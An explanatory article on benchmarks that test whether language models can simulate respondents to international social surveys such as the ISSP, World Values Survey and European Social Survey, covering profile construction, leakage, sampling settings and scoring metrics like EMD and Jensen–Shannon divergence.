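# Can language models reproduce the answers people give in international social surveys? Benchmarks, accuracy and differences between groups

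## What do these benchmarks test, and which surveys do they use?

Large survey programmes ask people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, work, government and family life. Since about 2023, researchers have used the survey records to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers write a profile of a real respondent, listing the person's country, age, sex, education and other traits. They give the model this profile and a survey question, and tell it to answer as that person would. A model in this role is a simulated respondent, and some papers call a set of them a "silicon sample". A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models.

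One item in *SocioBench* (2025), by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, gives the model a profile of a 69-year-old Lithuanian woman, a retired engineer and Orthodox Christian who lives with her retired partner and voted in the last general election. It asks how important she thinks it is for a good citizen "always to vote in elections", on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 3. In one run, its written reasoning alternated between 2 and 3 before settling on 3, largely because the profile recorded that she had voted. *SocioBench* counts the answer as correct only if it matches the number the woman herself gave, regardless of the model's reasoning.

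The usual case for simulated respondents is that they are cheaper and faster than fieldwork, at a time when cross-national surveys cost more and fewer people answer them (Wang, 2026, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*). In Britain, for example, the planners of the current European Social Survey round started with 4,275 addresses for face-to-face interviews because they expected a response rate of only 28%, according to the ESRC's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026). At the end of January, with two months of fieldwork left, the response rate was 28% for face-to-face interviews and 39% among people who could fill in the questionnaire on their own.

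Surveys are also slow. Members of the International Social Survey Programme choose a topic three years ahead, and the only release of the 2023 data was dated February 2026, after a delay caused by the pandemic, according to *International Social Survey Programme*, a page from GESIS, the German institute that archives the data. Wang, by contrast, tried 34.6 million times to get a survey answer from two small models on a university's computers.

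Simulated answers can mislead if the errors fall mainly on some groups. Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time for nine-tenths of a population and 20% of the time for the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is 38%, which doesn't show that the model is half as accurate for the minority. Uneven errors distort comparisons between groups even more. If two countries hold the same view of immigration and the model is ten points off in just one of them, the simulated data will show a national difference that does not exist. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) accordingly hold in *WORLDVALUESBENCH* that a model should perform similarly well for diverse demographic groups.

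### The survey programmes

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) began in 1984 with four countries that already had national social surveys: Australia, Germany, Great Britain and the United States. It has 45 member institutes, each representing one nation, according to GESIS's *Welcome to the International Social Survey Programme*. The ISSP (2022) reports that more than sixty countries have taken part over the years. The programme has no central budget, so each member pays for its own survey, often by attaching it to a larger national one. GESIS notes that even long-standing members miss a year when a grant application fails.

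Each year's ISSP survey covers one topic, such as religion or work, in a questionnaire of 60 questions. Benchmark builders call these topics domains. The ISSP repeats topics at intervals, and at least two-thirds of the questions in a repeat must come from earlier versions so that researchers can follow a country over time. According to CORS's *International Social Survey Programme*, the 2026 topic is the role of government, which was also the topic of the first survey in 1985.

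The World Values Survey (WVS) has a broader questionnaire and a wider reach. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and a non-profit association with its secretariat in Vienna now coordinates it, according to the WVS. The survey runs in waves that each last several years. In the seventh, from 2017 to 2022, 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories answered up to 290 common questions, according to Zhao and colleagues. The last update to that wave, in April 2024, added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

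The European Social Survey (ESS) covers fewer countries, a little over thirty, according to IHS's *European Social Survey Wave 12*. Its first nine waves, which it calls "rounds", ran from 2002 to 2018 and used only face-to-face interviews, as Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026) note in *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*. The survey is now moving to questionnaires that people complete themselves, partly because some countries are running short of good interviewers, according to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection*.

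All three programmes use probability samples, in which each person's chance of selection is known. In a quota sample, interviewers instead recruit set numbers of people from groups such as women or pensioners, taking whoever agrees. The ISSP and the ESS both forbid quotas and forbid replacing people who refuse with someone else. WVS teams draw national samples using procedures that differ from country to country. The rules below come from the ISSP's *Working Principles* (2022), the World Values Survey's dataset record, and the European Social Survey's sampling page and *Translation*.

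| | ISSP | WVS (wave 7) | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults | Residents aged 18 and over; 16 or 17 where that is the voting age | Residents aged 15 and over |
| Sample per country | Norm of 1,400, minimum of 1,000 | Effective sample of 1,200; 1,000 in small countries, 1,500 or more in very large ones | Effective sample of 1,500; 800 in small countries |
| Source questionnaire | British English | English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish | British English |
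| Languages | No fixed rule | Every language that at least 15% of the population speak | Every language that is the first language of at least 5% |

An "effective" sample of 1,500 gives estimates as precise as those from 1,500 people drawn purely at random. Survey teams often draw districts first and then people within them. Because neighbours tend to resemble each other, these teams have to interview more than 1,500 people to reach that precision.

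Even a probability sample may not represent a country's population. When seven in ten people do not respond, those who do may differ from those who don't, and a benchmark then uses their answers as the correct ones for the whole country. The ISSP asks its members to supply national figures on sex, age, education and employment with their data so that analysts can judge how representative each sample is.

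Translation can also make answers less comparable between countries. The ISSP recommends that two people translate the questionnaire independently and a third reconcile the drafts. At a minimum, two people should translate it together. The ESS follows a similar sequence and adds a pretest and written documentation. The WVS's central secretariat and archive monitor the work, and each translation must pass several stages of checking before fieldwork starts. The ISSP also requires every country to ask the questions in one block and in the same order, because an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one.

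The survey results are comparable, but not perfectly. In the data Wang and colleagues print for one 2014 ISSP item, the first two options are "Strongly agree" and "Agree" in most countries, but "I agree" and "I somewhat agree" in Venezuela. Jabkowski's review of 1,537 national surveys from five European projects found that sample designs and fieldwork differed substantially between projects and changed within them over the years.

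Personal traits are even harder to compare across countries. ISSP members used to collect them in whatever form their national survey required, and GESIS says that standardisation since then has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. The Lithuanian profile, for example, gives the woman 15 years of schooling and an occupation among "engineering professionals", but her education in the international coding is "lower secondary". Qwen3-32B's reasoning included this low category as something that might affect her political awareness. Some apparent model errors about a person may therefore originate in the profile.

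### Closed questions and ordered scales

The benchmarks use closed questions, which respondents answer by choosing from a fixed list of options, and leave out open questions, which they answer in their own words. Most of the closed questions have an ordered answer scale, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A question about which party someone voted for has no such order. Even when the options have an order, their numeric codes may not follow it. Zhao and colleagues had to rearrange WVS options such as "better off", "worse off" and "about the same", which were coded 1, 2 and 3. They also treated "don't know" as a missing answer because it has no place on the scale.

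The order of answers on a scale matters because some wrong answers are closer to the respondent's answer than others. If a respondent chose "strongly agree", a model that picks "agree" is much closer than one that picks "strongly disagree".

The length and direction of a scale also matter. The ISSP's standard version of the voting question runs from 1 to 7, while the printed Lithuanian example runs from 1 to 3. A random guess is therefore right one time in seven on the long scale and one time in three on the short one. The answer "3" is the strongest endorsement of voting on the short scale but falls below the midpoint of the long one. In a WVS question about leisure time, 1 means "very important" and 4 means "not at all important", the reverse of the voting question. A model that receives only the digits, without the labels a person could read on a card, has to infer which way the scale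 runs.

### What would count as success?

The claim that a model "can simulate survey respondents" can mean at least three things: that it predicts one person's answer, that it matches a group's answer distribution (the share of the group that chose each option), or that it preserves the differences between groups, including the ranking of countries. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

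Predicting each person's answer is a different task from matching the overall distribution of answers. If 70 out of 100 people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that predicts yes for everyone gets 70 answers right but misses the large minority who said no. A model that assigns 70 yeses and 30 noes at random matches the distribution exactly, but on average it predicts only 58 people's answers correctly.

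A model can rank countries correctly even when its estimates are far from the true shares. If 40, 50 and 60% of people in three countries answer yes, a model that returns 70, 72 and 74% gets the order right, but every estimate is too high and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from twenty points to four. Small errors can also reverse a ranking when the true shares are close together. If they are 48, 50 and 52%, a model that returns 51, 50 and 49% reverses the order, although no estimate is off by more than three points.

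In Wang's test on the ESS, models ranked countries moderately well on many questions, but their answers for individuals within a country were almost unrelated to what those individuals had said. This is possible because errors about individuals can cancel out in a country's average.

Which aim matters depends on how the data will be used. Filling in questions that a respondent skipped requires predicting that person's answers. Estimating how many people support a policy requires the right distribution of answers, regardless of who holds which view. Comparative researchers need the data to preserve differences between countries because, as Wang points out, their claims rest on how countries are ordered as much as on any one country's value.

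All of these aims require giving the model a profile. A related line of research asks the model survey questions without a profile and checks which population's answers are closest to the model's. Tao and colleagues (2024), whose work Wang summarises, compared five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories and found the closest match with English-speaking and Protestant European societies. This finding concerns the models' default answers, so it does not show whether the same models could answer as a Kenyan farmer when given a Kenyan farmer's profile. The defaults may well influence the simulated answers, but researchers have to test that separately.

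### Origins

Both lines of research took shape in 2023. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person backstories drawn from participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US election survey. According to Wang's summary, the correlations among the simulated answers to a set of political questions resembled those among the human answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA to compare models' answers with those of US demographic groups. Models tuned with human feedback came closest to wealthier, more educated and politically liberal Americans.

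Durmus and colleagues extended the question to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws partly on the WVS. They found that models' default answers were closer to those of some countries than others, and that naming a country in the prompt changed the answers but did not bring them into line with that country's. According to Wang and colleagues' comparison, OpinionQA includes respondents' personal traits but does not cover several regions of the world, while GlobalOpinionQA covers several regions but lacks the traits. SocioBench and WorldValuesBench have both.

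## How is a survey turned into a test for a language model?

For each survey, an archive publishes a data file and a codebook. The data file has one row per respondent and one column per question, with each answer stored as a number. The codebook gives the wording of each question and the answer each number stands for. To make a benchmark, researchers turn a respondent's row into a profile, a codebook entry into a question for the model, and the model's reply into a number they can compare with the one in the data file.

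### Extracting the questions

Wang and colleagues built SocioBench from ten ISSP surveys, one per domain, ranging from the 2012 survey on family and gender roles to the 2021 survey on health. The codebooks are PDF files, so the team prompted a language model to go through them page by page and return every entry in the same five parts: the variable's short name (such as "V9"), a label, the question, the numbered answer options, and any options that differ in particular countries. The model had to copy the English text unchanged and leave out instructions for interviewers.

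The team later wanted to add an earlier survey for each domain, but the format of the codebooks prevented them from extracting complete data for citizenship, family and social networks.

They then removed the open questions and invalid answers such as "Not applicable". This left 555 closed questions, with the number per topic ranging from 46 on social inequality to 60 each on national identity and the role of government.

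If a respondent's country has its own answer options for a question, SocioBench uses them instead of the standard ones. Otherwise, a model answering as a Venezuelan respondent, for example, would have to choose among options that the respondent never saw.

### Choosing the respondents

The ten surveys have 481,629 respondents. Asking a model every question for every respondent would take about 27 million prompts, so Wang and colleagues drew a sample of 500 people per domain, or 5,000 in all, which is about 1% of the total. They chose people at random within each country. The sample includes only the questions from each person's own domain, which makes 277,500 question–answer pairs.

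The citizenship domain includes 15 people from each of 28 countries and 16 from each of five others. Iceland therefore counts as much as India, and the overall score is closer to an average over countries than to an average over all their residents.

Fifteen people is also a very small sample for judging a single country. Each person answers up to 59 questions, so one unusual person can affect the results on all of them. To check the sample size, the team drew samples of 10,000 and 20,000 people, and the average accuracy of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed by only 0.11 percentage points. This suggests that the overall average is stable, but it doesn't show that the scores of individual countries are.

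### An example, from record to score

Wang and colleagues print the full prompt for a 31-year-old Australian woman from the citizenship survey. The question is again how important it is to always vote in elections, this time on the standard scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means "very important".

Her profile is a long list of labels and values. She left school after Year 10, works 40 hours a week for a private company and supervises 12 people. She is married, has no children at home and lives on the outskirts of a big city in South Australia. She has no religion and has never belonged to a trade union. She voted for a left or centre-left party in the last general election.

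The labels come straight from the archive, and some are hard to interpret. Her personal income appears as "5200" and her household's as "12000", with no currency and nothing to show whether the figures are monthly or yearly. Her occupation is given as "No answer". In the profile of the Lithuanian pensioner from the previous section, weekly working hours appear as "NAP (code 2 or 3 in WORK)", which means the question did not apply to her. An analyst can look this up in the codebook, but the model has to infer it from the label alone.

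The prompt has four parts:

1. An instruction to take on the role of a real individual and answer truthfully, using only the personal information provided.
2. The profile.
3. The question, with the options in shuffled order (here 4, 5, 7, 1, 2, 6, 3). Models can favour an option because of its place in the list, and shuffling keeps this from always helping the same answer. Each number keeps its original meaning.
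4. The reply format. The model has to give a justification of six to ten sentences and the number of its chosen option, in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read.

A program scores the reply by comparing the chosen number with the one in the respondent's record. Accuracy is the percentage of valid answers that match exactly, so an answer one point off is as wrong as one three points off. Wang and colleagues give an example for the same voting question, in which the model plays a 50-year-old Australian woman. The model answered 7 and wrote of strong beliefs about civic responsibility, but the real respondent had answered 4, so the reply counted as wrong.

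### Leakage

The 31-year-old's profile shows that she voted in the last election, and the model has to predict how important she thinks voting is. People who vote are more likely to think that voting matters, so the profile reveals part of the answer. This problem is called leakage, which means that the prompt contains the answer or something close to it. How much a trait reveals can depend on the country. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so this woman's vote is weaker evidence of her views than the Lithuanian woman's.

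Wang measured leakage in the 2026 study based on the European Social Survey. The first version of the profiles had 27 variables, and seven of them overlapped with the survey questions. One of the seven, the number of people with whom the respondent could discuss intimate matters, was itself a survey question. The correlation between the model's and the respondents' answers to that question was 0.85 with the variable in the profile and 0.04 without it. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For how often people meet socially, the correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.04, and for voting from 0.14 to −0.04.

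For the other four variables, the leaked information made the results worse. The correlation for health was −0.33 with the answer in the profile and −0.09 without it. Wang attributes this to the model reading the scale backwards. In the ESS health question, 1 stands for "very good", so a model that returns a high number for someone whose profile lists very good health picks the wrong end of the scale. Checking for leakage only among suspiciously good scores would miss these cases.

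Averaged over all 42 questions, the leaked variables raised the correlation only from 0.044 to 0.070, partly because losses on some questions offset gains on others. The two runs used different numbers of respondents, so small differences between their results may be noise. Wang removed all seven variables and kept the other 20.

SocioBench's citizenship profiles still include whether people voted, which party they chose and how often they attend religious services. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the simulated answers will be used. Researchers filling in a question that someone skipped have that person's other answers and should use them. But if they hope to replace a survey altogether, they may know only people's age, sex, education and region, so accuracy measured with voting history in the profiles will be too optimistic.

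### WorldValuesBench: separating traits from values

Zhao and colleagues built WorldValuesBench from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. That wave has 50 technical variables (such as the date and place of the interview), 31 demographic and socioeconomic variables, and 259 questions on values and opinions. The researchers derived 42 questions about the respondent's background from the technical and demographic variables. They kept 239 of the 259 value questions, dropping those that lacked an ordered scale, were specific to a region or made sense only after an earlier question. They then rewrote each value question as a single request for a rating, such as how important leisure time is "on a scale of 1 to 4".

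This separation prevents the most obvious leakage, because no question can serve as both trait and target. Subtler leakage is still possible because religion is one of the background variables, and knowing a person's religion makes it much easier to predict their answers to questions on religious belief.

The full dataset has more than 21 million examples from about 93,000 people. Zhao and colleagues put 70% of the people in a training set, 15% in a validation set and 15% in a test set. The training and test sets contain different people but the same questions, so good test results would show that a trained model can predict new people's answers to familiar questions. They would not show that it can predict answers to a new questionnaire.

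For their own experiment, the researchers used a much smaller "probe set". It has 36 questions, the first three from each of the survey's 12 topics, and divides people into 48 groups by continent, urban or rural residence, and four levels of education. Two groups in rural Oceania had too few people, so the researchers drew five answers per question from each of the other 46, for a total of 8,280 examples. The prompt names the person's country rather than just the continent.

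The model predicts one participant's rating at a time and gives an explanation with it. The benchmark then pools the predictions and compares their distribution with that of the real answers, without scoring each prediction individually. Every group contributes five answers regardless of its size, so the pooled distribution does not describe any actual population. The comparison tests whether a model can cover a wide variety of people, not whether it can estimate world opinion.

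### LLM-S³ and AlignSurvey

*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLM-S³, which covers more kinds of data but is much less international. Its eleven public datasets include five large American surveys, on subjects from elections to household energy, and one survey of Europeans' views on a basic income. Others, such as the viewing records of a video website, are not opinion surveys.

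LLM-S³ has two tasks. In one, the model gets some of a person's attributes and predicts the missing ones. In the other, it generates a table of invented respondents from a general description of the population, sometimes with real statistics added, such as the age distribution. The second task often failed because the model returned too few rows or wrote prose instead of a table. Failure rates for the two Llama models ranged from 15% to 58%.

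Leakage seems likely in at least one of the eleven datasets. For the American election survey, the model must predict whether a person took part in each of three political activities, and the inputs include a variable called "particip_count". If this variable counts the person's political activities, as its name suggests, a zero would mean that all three answers are "no". The accuracy on these questions, between 68 and 86%, is hard to interpret without knowing what the variable measures.

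*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to cover the whole survey process, including the interviews that researchers often hold before they write a questionnaire. In its four tasks, the model guesses a person's traits from part of an interview, continues an interview in the person's voice, predicts whether the person's attitude to a topic is positive, neutral or negative, and answers closed questions. Only the last task resembles SocioBench.

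AlignSurvey includes 161 interviews by social scientists and 1,679 online questionnaires, all collected for the benchmark. A separate training collection has more than 400,000 survey records, including the ESS's eleventh round. However, the closed-question tests use only the team's own questionnaire, the US General Social Survey and a Chinese survey of household incomes. The benchmark therefore does not test how well models reproduce the European answers in the training collection.

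| | Source of the test questions | Countries | Traits in the profile | What the model predicts | Form of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocioBench | Ten ISSP surveys, 2012–2021 | 25 to 39 per domain | 44 to 47 | One person's answer | Option number and justification |
| WorldValuesBench, probe set | WVS wave 7 | 64 countries and territories in the full dataset | 3 | One person's answer, pooled by group | Rating and explanation |
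| LLM-S³ | Eleven public datasets | Largely the United States; one European survey | Varies by dataset | A person's missing attributes, or a whole dataset | Option, number or table |
| AlignSurvey, closed questions | Own questionnaire and two national surveys | United States and China for the national surveys | Varies by survey | One person's answer, also pooled by group | One labelled option |
| Wang's ESS test | ESS round 11 | 30 | 20 | One person's answer, also averaged by country | A single number |

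### How much goes into the profile

A profile with three traits, such as a city-dwelling Brazilian with a university degree, fits many people, who give different answers. If 45% of them chose the most common answer to a question, no method that uses only those three traits can have an expected accuracy above 45% on that question. With 47 traits, nearly every profile is unique, so a model could in principle do better. But a longer profile also has more leakage and irrelevant detail.

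To find out which traits matter, Wang sorted the ESS variables into ten blocks, such as political identity and household composition. Some runs added a single block to a minimal profile, and others removed a single block from the full profile. The country name had by far the largest effect on how well the model ranked countries.

Deleting the sentence that states a trait can leave clues to it elsewhere in the profile. ESS region codes begin with the country code, so a profile that omits the country name but keeps the region still identifies the country. Even with both removed, a simple classifier trained on the profiles identified the right country out of 30 in 29% of cases, compared with 3% for always guessing the same country. The main clues were the wording of the categories for education, marital status and main activity. A "no country" condition therefore underestimates how much a model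 depends on knowing the country.

Researchers also have to choose how to phrase the traits. SocioBench uses the archive's labels, while Wang wrote short sentences such as "I live in Germany" and "I am female". SocioBench names the party a person voted for, but Wang left out party names and notes that this may have made individuals harder to predict.

### Role-play or prediction, and in which language

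SocioBench tells the model to be the respondent, which is called first-person prompting. WorldValuesBench uses third-person prompting, which asks the model to predict the answer of a participant with certain attributes. When Wang tried both with Qwen 2.5-7B, the average correlation with individuals' answers within a country was almost the same, 0.027 in the first person and 0.029 in the third. This is despite the fact that the two approaches could well produce different answers, since a model playing a character may give the answer that best suits the character, while a model making a prediction may give the most common answer among such people.

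Researchers also choose the language of the prompt. Wang used English for all 30 countries. Wang and colleagues describe SocioBench as multilingual, but the prompts they print are in English, including the one for the Lithuanian woman. The ISSP's source questionnaire is also in English, so the model gets something close to the original question, while most respondents answered a translation. The section on remedies covers whether prompts in the respondents' own languages work better.

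### Getting an answer out of the model

In SocioBench, WorldValuesBench, AlignSurvey and Wang's test, each prompt asks for one answer, which suits a comparison with one person. To estimate how a group's answers are distributed, researchers repeat the prompt for many profiles and count the answers.

The result then depends partly on the software's settings. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to the answer 7, 20% to 6, and 10% each to 5 and 4. The software picks an answer using these probabilities, which a setting called temperature can adjust. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the value in SocioBench, the software squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 86, 10, 2 and 2%. SocioBench also sets a cut-off called "top p" to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely answers, adding them in order until their total reaches 95%. Only 7 and 6 remain,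 so the software never returns a 4, even though the model assigned it 10%. Actual replies in SocioBench may vary more than this, because the model also writes a justification and the wording differs from run to run. Still, such settings make the answers less varied than the model's probabilities imply, which matters a great deal when the aim is to reproduce how much people disagree.

Researchers can read the answer probabilities directly from the model. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt ends exactly where the answer should begin, researchers can take the probabilities of answer tokens such as "1", "2" and "3" and rescale them to add up to 1, which gives a distribution of answers. Santurkar and colleagues used this method for OpinionQA. It needs only one run per question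 and no random sampling, but some companies do not give users access to the probabilities. The method also does not suit prompts like SocioBench's, where the reply starts with a bracket or a sentence instead of the answer.

A third method is to ask the model what percentage of people with a given profile would choose each option. This works with any model, but it changes the task from answering as a person to estimating a statistic, and the percentages a model writes may not match its token probabilities. A model that scores well with one method therefore may not score well with another.

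Smaller details of the prompt can matter too. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly lower when the prompt asked for a justification, by 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Qwen3-32B. Some prompts include a few solved examples, which can influence the answers considerably. In a test on Americans' means of transport, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found that the model chose one option 82% of the time when all the examples had that answer, and 58% of the time when none did. Scale labels matter as well. For 39 of Wang's 42 questions, the prompt gave only a range of numbers, such as 0–10, and this alone could make the model rank countries in reverse.

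Finally, the program has to find the answer in the reply. Wang's program took the first number. This worked for more than 99% of replies in three of the four main conditions, but when Llama 3.1-8B answered in the third person, the program rejected 23%. Some of those replies contained no number, some a number far outside the scale, and others a stray number followed by a valid answer. Four looser rules barely changed the results. The rejected replies were concentrated in questions with wide scales, on which the models otherwise did best, so the remaining answers were not a fair sample. Wang therefore drew no conclusion from Llama about whether first-person or third-person prompts work better.

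## How is agreement between the model and people scored?

Which of two models better reproduces people's answers can depend on the score. Suppose that people answer a question with five ordered options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", in shares of 10, 35, 25, 20 and 10%. Two models predict each person's answer from a profile that contains nothing useful for this question. The "constant model" gives option 2 for everyone. The "sampling model" draws each person's answer at random, with the true shares as probabilities.

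In the formulas below, pₖ is the share of people who chose option k, and qₖ is the share of the model's answers that fall on option k.

### Exact matches

Individual accuracy, the exact-match score that SocioBench uses, is:

accuracy = exact matches ÷ valid answers

The constant model is right for the 35% of people who chose option 2. The sampling model is right only when its random draw matches the person's answer, which has a probability of 0.10² + 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.245, or 24.5%.

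The treatment of unusable replies can greatly affect a model's accuracy score. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B for a probability for each option, 57% of its replies to questions from the US General Social Survey were unusable. Its accuracy was 51% on the valid replies, but 22% if every unusable reply counted as wrong.

### Near misses on ordered scales

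Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the person's:

MAE = average of |model's answer − person's answer|

The constant model is off by 1.05 steps on average. A model that always gives option 3 is off by 0.95 steps, although it is exactly right for only 25% of people. Guessing the most common answer for everyone gives the most exact matches, but guessing the median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted in order, gives the lowest MAE.

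Some researchers convert this error into another kind of "accuracy". *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) puts answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and, for some datasets, defines accuracy as 100 minus the absolute error. By that definition, the model that always gives option 3 is 76% accurate.

Earth mover's distance (EMD), also called Wasserstein distance, extends the idea to whole distributions. It treats the model's answers as piles of earth and measures how far one would have to move them, on average, to build the human distribution. On an ordered scale with K options, it needs only the cumulative shares:

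EMD = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₖ₋₁ − Gₖ₋₁|, with k = K

Here Fⱼ is the share of people who chose option j or a lower one, and Gⱼ is the same share of the model's answers. In the example, the first four cumulative shares are 10, 45, 70 and 90% for people and 0, 100, 100 and 100% for the constant model. The gaps between them add up to an EMD of 1.05 steps. *ChronoCulture* (2026) divides the distance by the length of the scale to make questions with different scales comparable, which gives 1.05 ÷ 4 = 0.26. The sampling model's EMD is 0.

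*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real example from a ten-point question about religion. Among middle-aged American men, 37% chose 10 and the rest were spread over the scale, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. The normalised EMD was 0.365, or an average shift of about 3.3 of the nine possible steps.

EMD counts the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "neither", which may not be how people use the scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution for this reason, and averages the EMD with a measure that ignores the order of the options.

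### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The usual measure that ignores order is Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with the average of the two, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) ÷ 2:

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ ÷ mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ ÷ mₖ)

Σ means a sum over all options, and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. For the constant model, the average distribution is 5, 67.5, 12.5, 10 and 5%. The two sums are 0.318 and 0.567, and the JSD is their average, 0.44. The sampling model's JSD is 0, given enough draws.

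JSD ignores the order of the answers, so it also works for questions without one, but this is a weakness on ordered questions. If everyone answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 both get a JSD of 1, the worst possible value. Zhao and colleagues made the same point about a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, before choosing EMD for WorldValuesBench.

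The two measures can therefore rank models differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, had models predict national answer distributions from the World Values Survey. Without extra training, Llama3-8B-Base scored better than Vicuna1.5-13B on 1 − JSD (0.765 against 0.754, where higher is better) but worse on EMD (0.101 against 0.095, where lower is better).

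Papers also differ in what they call JSD. With base-2 logarithms, as in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), it runs from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, its maximum is 0.69. Some researchers take the square root, whose proper name is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) abbreviates that as "JSD" too. Many then subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better. The constant model's score depends heavily on these choices:

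| Version | Base-2 logarithm | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − divergence | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1 − distance | 0.33 | 0.45 |

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) scores agreement on GlobalOpinionQA as 1 minus the distance. Cao and colleagues cite that paper but describe their measure as 1 minus the divergence. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) follows both papers and defines "simulation accuracy" as 1 minus the divergence. It then calculates how evenly this accuracy is spread over countries.

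Small samples lower the expected score even for a model that matches the population perfectly. Jian and colleagues compare the model with groups such as young women in one country, and keep groups with as few as 11 respondents. Eleven people drawn from the example population will rarely match its true shares. A model that reproduced those shares exactly would have an average JSD of about 0.09 against such a sample, so its expected score would be 0.91 instead of 1. With 300 respondents, the expected score would be only about 0.002 below 1.

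### Why individual accuracy and distribution match conflict

The following table shows the scores for five ways of answering the example question. In the fourth row, the model's probabilities equal the true shares, but the software samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes common answers more common. SocioBench uses this temperature.

| How the model answers | Individual accuracy | MAE, in steps | JSD | Normalised EMD |
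|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 2 | 35% | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Always option 3 | 25% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Draws from the true shares | 24.5% | 1.28 | 0 | 0 |
| True shares at temperature 0.5 | 28% | 1.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Draws evenly from all five options | 20% | 1.47 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

If the profiles do not help predict which person gave which answer, the model's expected accuracy is Σ pₖqₖ. Moving any of the model's answers from a less common option to the most common one raises this sum, so the model maximises expected accuracy by giving everyone the most common answer. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, the minority answer then disappears from the model's output. To match the distribution of people's answers, the model would have to give some people the minority answer and guess which ones.

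Better information about individuals reduces the conflict between the two measures. A model that predicted every person's answer correctly would score perfectly on both. Survey profiles contain far too little information for that, so the conflict remains.

Matching the distribution also doesn't show whether the model assigns the right views to the right people. Ahn and colleagues note that shuffling a model's answers among the respondents leaves the distribution unchanged. They also found that training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the predictions then captured less than half as much of people's stable, question-specific views.

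*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation. Each respondent's score measured how well they could tell 18 true statements from 18 false ones. When the model saw five real respondents' answers and then rated all the statements in one reply, the distribution of scores was fairly close to the human one (an EMD of 0.23), but the correlation with individuals' scores was only 0.18. When it rated the statements one at a time without examples, the distribution was further from the human one (an EMD of 0.48), but the correlation rose to 0.31.

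### Log-loss and the Brier score

The conflict arises because the model has to give one answer per person. If it gives a probability for each option instead, a single forecast can serve both aims. A forecast of 10, 35, 25, 20 and 10% for every person matches the distribution exactly, and its most likely option is still right 35% of the time.

Two common scores for such forecasts are log-loss and the Brier score. For each person:

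log-loss = −ln(probability given to the person's actual answer)

Brier score = Σ (qₖ − yₖ)²

Here qₖ is the probability the model gave to option k for that person, and yₖ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both scores. The average log-loss is 1.50 for a forecast of the true shares and 1.61 for a forecast that gives each option 20%. A model that puts 96% on option 2 and 1% on each of the others scores 3.01. If it puts 100% on option 2, the log-loss is infinite if even one person chooses another option. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence less severely. It is 0.755 for the true shares, 0.80 for equal probabilities and 1.30 for complete certainty about option 2.

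Both are "proper" scoring rules, meaning a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues use both, along with a version of EMD that compares the forecast with one person's answer. This version is not proper, because a model can improve its score by being overconfident. In the example, a forecast of the true shares is on average 1.28 steps from a person's answer, while a forecast that is certain of option 3 is only 0.95 steps away.

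### Correlation of country means

For comparisons between countries, researchers often take the average answer in each country, once for people and once for the model, and correlate the two sets of averages:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the human average in country i, yᵢ is the model's average there, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all countries. The result runs from −1 to 1. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the countries' ranks.

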